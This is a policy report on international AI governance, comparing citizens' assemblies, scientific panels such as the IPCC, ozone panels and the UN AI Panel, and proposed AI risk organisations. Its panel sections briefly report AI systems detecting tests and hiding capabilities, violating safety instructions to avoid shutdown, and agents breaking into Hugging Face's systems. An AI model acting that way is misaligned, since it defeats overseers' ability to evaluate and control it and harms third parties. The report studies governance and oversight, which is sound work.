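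The complaint about vague advice is easier to answer, because the climate assembly's organisers chose a vague question. The complaint about power is stronger now than it would be during treaty talks, when negotiators would have a text to change and could agree in advance to respond to citizens' proposals.

Verhulst and Chwalisz also suggest a compromise for EU policy, in which several countries hold national assemblies on a common question. This would suit a treaty because each assembly could report to the government that instructs its country's diplomats. However, people in a rich country would never have to defend their proposals to someone in a poor one who might be worse off under them. A joint meeting of members from each national assembly would let some of them discuss the proposals face to face.

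### Who sets the question and picks the witnesses

Organisers can influence the result without telling anyone what to think. In the Global Assembly, the expert committee concentrated on what the world could do within five years, so members hardly discussed "degrowth", the view that rich economies should stop expanding. They also said much less about adapting to climate change than about cutting emissions, although many came from countries where adaptation is urgent.

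A diverse membership did not guarantee a wide range of arguments. Before the assembly, 32 per cent of members said climate change was not a global crisis, and 8 per cent said they did not know. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. Some members may have changed their minds or kept quiet, and others may never have had a firm opinion, since many felt they knew too little to answer the recruitment question.

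The Swiss assembly had a more direct conflict of interest. The main speaker on the first day came from the EPFL AI Center, which organised the event, and he spoke again on the second. In one proposal, members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have reached that view on their own, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on an 11-point scale. But they had heard only one selection of speakers, so they were badly placed to judge what a different selection would have told them.

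Companies have the same conflict, with more money at stake. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can sincerely ask the public how its chatbot should behave without asking whether it should build a more powerful one.

For a treaty, the organisers could give opponents and supporters of strict limits an equal say over the briefing material, much as the Maryland researchers did for their survey on autonomous weapons. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses and to reject the question if they think it is badly worded. These safeguards take time, and the Global Assembly's organisers had so little that they dropped plans for better teaching materials.

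### Using AI to translate and summarise

Language was one of the Global Assembly's worst problems, and the one AI could help with most. Interpreters often reduced a long personal story to a single sentence. One member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed an interpreter replacing a woman's opinion with a different one. Members who spoke English seemed more confident and tended to dominate.

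Curato and colleagues suggest using speech recognition for literal, real-time translation and keeping human interpreters to explain context. Members could then replay statements they missed, and recordings would help catch interpreters who changed the meaning. The evaluators also warn against relying on technology that needs a fast connection, because some members had only a smartphone and faced frequent power cuts. Machine translation is also likely to be weakest in languages with little written material online, and international talks often already neglect the people who speak them.

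Summarising is riskier than translating because it involves deciding what matters. In the 2023 online exercise, analysts used language models to map opinion across hundreds of statements, which would take people much longer. But a model can understate a disagreement or omit a minority view, and few members would have time to check the summary against the original discussion. The model's developer may also be one of the companies an AI treaty would regulate.

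The Swiss members avoided the problem by deliberating without AI, which was practical for 40 people who shared a language. A worldwide assembly could use software to write first drafts of the discussion summaries, and keep the raw transcripts so that independent checkers could compare the two. Each small group should then correct the summary of its discussion, in its own language, before the editors use it.

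## How do scientific panels inform treaties, and what can AI panels learn from them?

Governments negotiating on the climate and the ozone layer rely on standing scientific panels for a shared account of the facts. Governments approve the climate panel's main summary line by line, as part of a process that takes years. The ozone panels publish without government approval, and the parties to the ozone treaty have used the panels' findings to tighten a binding limit in less than two years.

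### The climate panel

Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses published research but does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report, then they and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among the nominees. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors.

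Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they have dealt with each one properly. Reviewers submitted more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume.

Governments then meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 member states go through it line by line, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The representatives decide by consensus, but the authors can reject wording that the full report does not support. A government that still disagrees can ask the IPCC to record its view. The full report, which is far longer, needs only general acceptance.

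Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes five to seven years, but it makes it harder for governments to dispute a text they have already approved, though some still do. In 2015 the Paris climate conference asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. Governments approved its summary in October 2018. Two months later, at the next round of climate talks, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The climate treaties do not oblige governments to tighten a limit when the IPCC reports bad news.

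### The ozone panels

Article 6 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol requires the parties to review their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, based on current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review. One panel now assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses how ozone loss affects people and nature. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses whether industry can manage without the chemicals.

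Many of the technology panel's experts have come from companies that made or used those chemicals. Engineers from electronics companies, for example, sat on its committee on solvents because their factories used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to clean circuit boards. They knew which substitutes worked on a production line, and much of that knowledge was not in any journal. They also had an obvious conflict of interest. It helped that the companies had different interests, since a manufacturer that had found a substitute had little reason to protect a chemical company's sales. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel's rules require its reports to reflect minority views.

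The parties can ask the panels, by formal decision, how quickly industry could stop using a particular chemical, and they can request extra reports between the main reviews, but they do not approve the text of the reports. The panels estimate how different schedules would affect the ozone layer and whether industry could meet them, without choosing the limit themselves.

### From a finding to a binding limit

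The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In June 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. The panels' work informed the next tightening of the treaty.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 1991 | The science panel reports that ozone over the middle latitudes is thinning in spring and summer as well as in winter |
| Late 1991 | The technology panel reports that industry could give up almost all CFCs well before 2000 |
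| February 1992 | President George H. W. Bush announces that the United States will stop making CFCs by the end of 1995 |
| 25 November 1992 | The parties, meeting in Copenhagen, bring the phase-out forward to 1 January 1996 |
| 22 September 1993 | The new date becomes binding on every party |

The whole sequence took 23 months, and no parliament had to ratify the result. Article 2 of the protocol lets the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. A proposal must circulate six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties. It also binds parties that voted against it, so a government that cannot accept the new limit has to leave the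 treaty. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. As in the landmine talks in Oslo, the possibility of a vote probably discouraged parties from holding out.

Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties adopted such an amendment at the same Copenhagen meeting, adding two groups of chemicals and a pesticide, methyl bromide. It entered into force in June 1994, nine months after the adjustment, and at first bound only a minority of the parties.

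The panels were one of several causes of the earlier date. The largest producer had already committed itself, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. But the treaty had a review scheduled for 1992, so the panels' findings arrived when governments already had to make a decision.

An AI treaty could copy the procedure. It might list a threshold of computing power above which a training run needs permission, and let the parties adjust it after each scientific report. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power, the parties could lower the threshold within months. If the danger came from something the treaty did not list, such as large groups of AI agents working together, the parties would need an amendment and a new round of ratification, so the drafters would have to choose carefully what to list at the start. They would also have no single physical quantity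 that tracked the danger fairly well, as the amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere did for ozone negotiators.

### Choosing the UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended a list. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

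On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States, which had requested the vote, opposed the list along with Paraguay. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Choosing different experts would not have answered this objection, because it was to the UN working on AI at all. Many US allies, including the EU countries, Canada, Australia and South Korea, welcomed the Panel.

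Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against one person without voting against the other 39. Being able to challenge individual candidates before the vote would have helped, though governments could also misuse this to remove experts they found inconvenient.

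The United Kingdom's representative raised a more practical concern, urging the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Four months later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* noted that the founding resolution did not specify how the Panel should set its rules. Its author, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a meeting of all member states sets such rules.

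### What the Panel found

The General Assembly mandated the Panel to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, without recommending policies. Its members first met in March 2026. They held a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after their appointment. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the Panel, said they wrote it in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch.

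The Panel's main finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The Panel's figures run only to May 2026, and the field has advanced since then.

Several findings bear on a treaty. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may detect when they are being tested and could hide what they can do. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per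 cent, so a treaty without them would leave out most of the activity it was meant to govern.

The Panel also reported benefits, such as AI tools that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The tools worked well partly because a care network already existed to treat the patients they identified.

The members said they could not yet draw confident conclusions on some questions. They did not know whether AI's gains on individual tasks would produce growth across the economy. Evidence on jobs was mixed. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel also thought that the risk of AI helping terrorists make biological weapons was poorly understood.

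The Panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence about which work. This gap is more awkward for negotiators because it means the Panel can tell governments much more about why they might want a treaty than about what to put in it.

The founding resolution also excludes military matters from the Panel's work. Governments worried about AI in weapons or intelligence will need another source of evidence, even though a single frontier AI system may have both civilian and military uses.

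The Panel's definition of AI has been contentious. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that its wording obscures the people who design AI systems more than earlier OECD and EU definitions did. Salvaggio concedes that the Panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Still, the worry is reasonable for treaty drafters, who may borrow a definition because 40 experts agreed on it and then discover that it affects who is liable.

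### The first thematic briefs

Between annual reports, the Panel can publish briefs on particular subjects. The first covered an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published an unedited version on 21 September, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, as the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains. A brief on helping countries build their own AI capacity followed in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

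A panel on a cycle like the IPCC's could not have responded to an incident within the same season. But according to Oweke, the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The first brief quickly drew criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned why the Panel had chosen this incident, complained that it had treated the incident mainly as a failure to make a model follow human intentions rather than a failure of corporate oversight, and called the Panel opaque.

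The disagreement is partly about emphasis, because the Panel did say that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity, but then described the agents' behaviour as the graver concern. The complaint about opacity is stronger. The United Kingdom's request implied that the Panel should publish rules for choosing its subjects, and if it had, critics could at least check whether it had followed them.

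### The International AI Safety Report

The other large assessment, the International AI Safety Report, has a narrower subject, the risks of advanced AI, and looser ties to governments. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, leads it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a page by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), 100 experts contributed to the full edition, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

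DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) summarises existing research, as the UN AI Panel does. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and how well developers can test for and reduce those risks. Government nominees comment on drafts, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

The 2025 edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It found broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but wide disagreement about whether later ones would. Another edition followed in early 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a meeting that February that a key new risk was the rapid rise of AI agents, which can work for long periods and use credentials and the internet with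 less human oversight.

Pouget and colleagues list several limits of the interim version. It left out AI's benefits and narrower systems such as facial recognition. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The writers used published sources and had no way to include classified or company data, or to hear from the public. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel objected in a short dissent that the tone was "excessively negative".

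The two assessments are less independent than they may look. They share a leader, and the UN AI Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early have too little evidence and those that wait for more may act too late. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A negotiator who finds the same claim in both should not count it as two independent confirmations.

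### Six design choices

The table sets the four bodies side by side. The row on data for the Safety Report describes the interim version.

| Choice | IPCC | Ozone panels | UN AI Panel | AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | An elected bureau, from nominations | Parties choose the panels' leaders; governments nominate many of the experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers |
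| Who sets the questions | Governments approve the outline | Parties, by formal decision | The Panel, within its resolution | The host government set the scope |
| Who approves the text | Governments, for the summary | The panels | The Panel | The chair |
| How dissent appears | Governments' views on request; graded confidence in findings | Minority views, in the technology panel's reports | A general notice that members may disagree on some points | Advisers may publish a dissent |
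| How often | Every five to seven years, plus special reports | At least every four years; the technology panel every year | Every year, plus briefs | About every year |
| Access to data | Published research | Published research, members' industrial knowledge, parties' production figures | Existing research | Published sources |

The UN AI Panel is weakest on questions and data. No treaty body asks it anything specific, so its members decided for themselves what governments needed to know. The result covers topics from crop forecasts to loss of control, which is useful background, but a treaty drafter needs answers to more specific questions. For example, a drafter might want to know whether an outside inspector could detect a training run above a given size, or how long a secret one could stay hidden. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from UN member states, so governments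 could put such questions to it now, before they agree on a negotiating mandate.

Better access to data would take more work. The parties to the ozone treaty must report how much of each chemical they make and use, and the technology panel's engineers knew the factories. The AI panels mostly have to work with what companies publish. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could receive confidential data from companies and pass on an aggregated or anonymous version. They think the government AI safety institutes are well placed to help. Putting company engineers on the Panel would copy the ozone model more directly. But Oweke notes that four of the 40 members already work mainly for large US technology companies, and *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports links to the funders of AI companies.

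### Should governments help to write the report?

Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the UN's panel resemble the IPCC, with governments deeply involved. They argued that scientific rigour alone does not win political support. They said officials who spend years negotiating a summary get to know the scientists and the subject, and take that knowledge into other talks. The UN would provide legitimacy, while a separate body led by independent scientists would work faster, publishing an annual report on advanced AI alone.

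The UN did nearly the opposite by creating a Scientific Panel on AI that is led by scientists and says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Pouget and colleagues had warned that a design like this might dilute attention to AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The Panel has not diluted that attention so far, since its first brief was about loss of control.

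The second half is harder to judge. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a light link that would let governments give the Panel administrative guidance. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke argues that a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. He had negotiated for the side that lost this argument, but his point is fair, because governments can easily ignore a report they had no part in.

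Bengio argued for separation at the launch, saying that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. They think the danger is greatest where scientists must estimate the likelihood of future events. A report on catastrophic risks from AI would consist largely of such estimates.

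Speed is an even stronger argument. The UN AI Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a six-year cycle would contain about ten doublings:

72 months ÷ 7 months ≈ 10.3 doublings, and 2^10.3 ≈ 1,260

If that pace held, systems at the end of the cycle could handle tasks more than a thousand times longer than systems at the start could. Even if progress slows, a report written on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that nobody used any more.

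Some models fall in between. IPBES also has governments approve its summaries, but in less detail, and its assessments take about three years. The UN's committee on atomic radiation is closer to what AI needs. Governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts but do not approve the text, and the General Assembly then passes a resolution acknowledging the report. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee has only 31 member countries and it avoids economic questions.

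The ozone panels are a partial answer to that doubt. They dealt with a subject that had large economic consequences and changing technology, and governments accepted their reports without approving them. Governments had a stake in the process because they could ask the questions and had to review the limits afterwards. Under an AI treaty, states could likewise commission reports and meet to respond to them, while scientists kept control of the text. Until there is a treaty, the Global Dialogue is the obvious place for governments to respond, and the Panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue's session in May 2027.

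Journalists at the launch asked the co-chairs whether the ban on recommendations makes the Panel too timid. One asked why it had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Another pointed out that the IPCC had explained the science for decades without enough effect. Ressa replied that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations. The ozone panels made none either, but they were far more useful to negotiators because they compared specific options. The UN AI Panel could compare the likely effects of three possible thresholds without endorsing any.

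### When the experts disagree about catastrophe

AI researchers disagree fundamentally about how AI will progress. Bengio said at the launch that some expect progress to level off and others expect it to continue exponentially. Some fear that AI will speed up AI research itself, with each version designing a better successor. A treaty that suits one of these futures might be pointless or badly inadequate in another.

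Consensus hides this kind of disagreement. Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. Suppose 20 members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the other 20 put it at 20 per cent. All 40 could sign a statement that the chance is at least 0.1 per cent. The average would be about 10 per cent, which none of them believes. A government couldn't learn from either figure that the experts were split, and it might well want a stricter treaty if it knew that half of them put the chance at 20 per cent.

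The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Authors separately grade their confidence in a finding by the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. The same system would help with some questions about AI, such as how often agents ignore instructions in tests. It is less suitable for an event that has never happened, where a number could make experts seem to know more than they do. Readers may also take "low confidence" to mean "low risk", when it means that the experts do not know.

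The UN AI Panel avoided that mistake in its brief on the Hugging Face incident. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts on its own and people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt it. The Panel did not predict a severe case, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. It separated what the incident had shown from what might happen later. The wording is careful, but the brief does not report how many members leaned each way or why.

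A panel could go further by identifying exactly where its members disagree. Bengio said that economists who disagree about AI's effects usually expect different levels of AI capability. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, members who cannot agree on a single probability may still agree on conditional statements. For example, they might agree that a given safeguard would probably hold if capabilities levelled off next year but would probably fail if they kept growing for five years. Each group could also name the observation that would change its mind, such as an agent evading a shutdown outside a laboratory. The parties to a treaty could then agree in advance to review their limits if such an event occurred.

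Some disagreement would remain, and the simplest way to show it is a short signed statement by the minority. The Irish dissent took only a few words and gave readers information that the main text could not. Governments may quote whichever side suits them, as they already do with experts outside the panels. But a minority that can publish its reasons has less cause to block or weaken the main finding, and a panel that has to report every year does not have months to spend on a sentence that everyone will sign.

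## What would an international AI risk organisation do?

No global body can order a company to stop training an AI system, or even require it to report a dangerous test result. An AI risk organisation is a proposed international body that would assess, monitor or limit dangerous AI, though its supporters often disagree about which of these it should do. Together, the main proposals cover eight tasks. Governments would give up little control by letting the body assess risks, far less than by letting it license or cap development.

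### What each task requires

| Task | Staff | Data | Legal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risk | Scientists, mostly part-time | Published research, ideally also companies' test results | A mandate to publish |
| Set standards | Technical specialists and national experts | Test methods, records of past failures | States agree to apply the standards or declare how they differ |
| Certify national regulators | Auditors and lawyers | National laws, regulators' files | A right to audit governments, and a penalty for failing |
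| Collect incident reports | A small team of analysts | Reports of failures and near misses | A duty to report, with protection for those who do |
| Coordinate emergencies | Duty officers at all hours | Technical details within hours, some of them secret | Authority to issue warnings, perhaps to request a halt |
| License or cap development | Inspectors and AI engineers | Training plans, the location and use of chips | Binding limits on companies, through national law |
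| Run joint safety research | Leading researchers | Access to the most capable models | Agreements on security and ownership |
| Share benefits | Trainers and fund managers | What each country lacks | Commitments to pay |

Scientific panels already assess risks, so the harder questions are about the other tasks.

A standard turns a general duty, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, into a procedure that different laboratories would carry out the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for nearly every country without a new treaty for each one. Under its founding convention of 1944, two-thirds of a council of states can adopt a standard, which takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all members object. A country that cannot comply must declare how its rules differ. This opt-out makes governments more willing to accept the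 system, but it would seriously weaken AI standards if the country opting out had the largest developers.

Common safety tests have attracted some interest in China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at a Shanghai AI conference in July, where several people volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. However, Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean information security and content control. Graylin therefore expects proposals about the misuse of AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks to do better in Beijing than proposals about losing control of AI.

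Incident reporting depends on people who have a reason to keep quiet. Under international aviation rules, accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, partly so that witnesses will talk. An AI company that expects a fine may decide not to classify a strange test result as an incident. Graylin and colleagues report that speakers at the Shanghai conference suggested rivals could share incident categories, a report format and urgency thresholds without adopting the same laws. The speakers' precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to prevent collisions between their ships even though they expected to remain adversaries.

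The World Health Organization is the nearest precedent for handling emergencies. Its regulations require governments to notify it within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The director-general, advised by an expert committee, decides whether to declare one, but the resulting recommendations are not binding. An AI organisation might have less time, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them within hours. It would need to know in advance whom to call in each government and company.

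Licensing AI systems and capping their computing power both limit development, but they require different skills. To license a system, officials have to judge whether it is safe enough, so they need to understand frontier AI about as well as its developers do. A cap requires measuring computing power instead, so the organisation mainly needs inspectors who can find chips and work out what they are being used for. But a cap also forbids large systems that are harmless, and it allows dangerous ones that are small enough to fall under the limit.

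*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes two reasons for caution about joint safety research. Ding studied US cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing information about the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A joint laboratory would be a safer investment if the countries paying for it had also agreed on limits.

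An international AI risk organisation may need to share the benefits of AI to attract a wide membership. According to Graylin and colleagues, most non-government groups put safety first in their submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, while governments gave priority to capacity building, meaning help with skills, data and computing power. An organisation that dealt only with risk might please campaigners but attract few developing countries.

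### Four institutions

Lewis Ho and colleagues divided most of these tasks among four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks, much as the climate panel does. It would have to keep governments from politicising its work.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most advanced models and help governments apply them. It might also monitor whether they did.
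- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or buys advanced AI and makes it available to countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for joint work on safety.

The hurdles for the Safety Project are efficiency and access to models. Hiring safety researchers away from frontier AI companies might make those companies less careful, but without those researchers the project might struggle to find good staff. Companies would also have to let outsiders study their most valuable products. Ho and several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they knew this obstacle firsthand, but their employer also had an interest in how it was resolved.

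The Collaborative and the Governance Organization could work against each other, because one spreads a technology that the other tries to restrain. They could also help each other if governments had to meet the safety standards to get access to the technology. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the two together might ease some of the geopolitical rivalry that makes AI dangerous.

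### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or AI systems. It would work in four steps.

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and has a regulator apply them to companies.
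3. The organisation audits the state and certifies it if its oversight is good enough.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

The organisation could make both trade restrictions a condition of certification, so every new member would add to the pressure on countries outside.

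ICAO likewise audits governments' oversight of aviation and leaves the airlines to national regulators. Much of the pressure to improve that oversight comes from individual countries. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and Mexico did not regain the top rating until September 2023. A government whose AI companies depended on foreign customers would have a similar reason to improve its oversight.

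The comparison is weaker for a government that develops AI for its own market or army. Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to AI than to planes, because a plane has to land at an airport, while a customs officer cannot easily tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

### A framework convention

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its parties would commit to sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making legitimate and inclusive decisions about the technology. More specific protocols would follow. Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, it would not be mainly about human rights.

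Governments could use the convention itself to create a body that assesses AI risks, then add a protocol on licensing if the evidence became strong enough. Negotiators could even draft an emergency protocol in advance, while people were calm.

However, a state could join the protocol that provides computing power and decline the protocol on risks, which limits how that power may be used. Drafters could prevent this by restricting subsidised computing to parties to the protocol on risks. That would be fair only if the limits did not fall mainly on countries still catching up.

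### A ban led by two powers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter system, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The institute, a US group, considers AI developers unlikely to learn to control superintelligence before they build it.

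The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and other states with power over AI development might join later. Each member would have a veto. A Technical Body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The limits would depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

| Training run or group of chips | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
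| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a monitored facility |

These strict limits would prevent developers from training new models at even a quarter of the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

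The rules on chips and training runs support each other. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed in a low-precision format performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16.

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with the largest unmonitored group of chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited scale, but only a week to reach the scale that requires approval.

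Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better algorithms, because these would let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power. The organisation would then have to decide which scientific questions people may study, a far more intrusive task than counting chips. They acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they see a greater risk on the current path. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

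Scher and colleagues want few governments to control changes to the agreement, so that it can respond quickly. If each Council member independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a change, two members would both accept it 81 per cent of the time (0.9²), but ten would all accept it only 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). A veto also favours the existing rule. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold permits increasingly dangerous systems, so a member who wanted looser limits could get them by blocking every attempt to lower it.

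### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already founded an international AI organisation, but it is not designed to limit dangerous AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam were among the countries that signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

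China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's text of the decision. Xinhua reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson said three days later that China was the first country to do so, that the organisation had 38 founding members, and that it was still being set up.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has three priorities, which are to help countries build AI capacity, match AI suppliers with users, and support the UN's work on AI, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards. WAICO also aims to promote safe AI, but none of these functions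 would let it license a model or stop a training run.

At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. That is 1,000 a year, or seven to eight for each of the 134 members of the developing countries' bloc at the UN. The training would help some officials and engineers, but it would not close the gap in computing power.

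The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 members it listed in August cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their combined population is closer to 40 per cent of the world's, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

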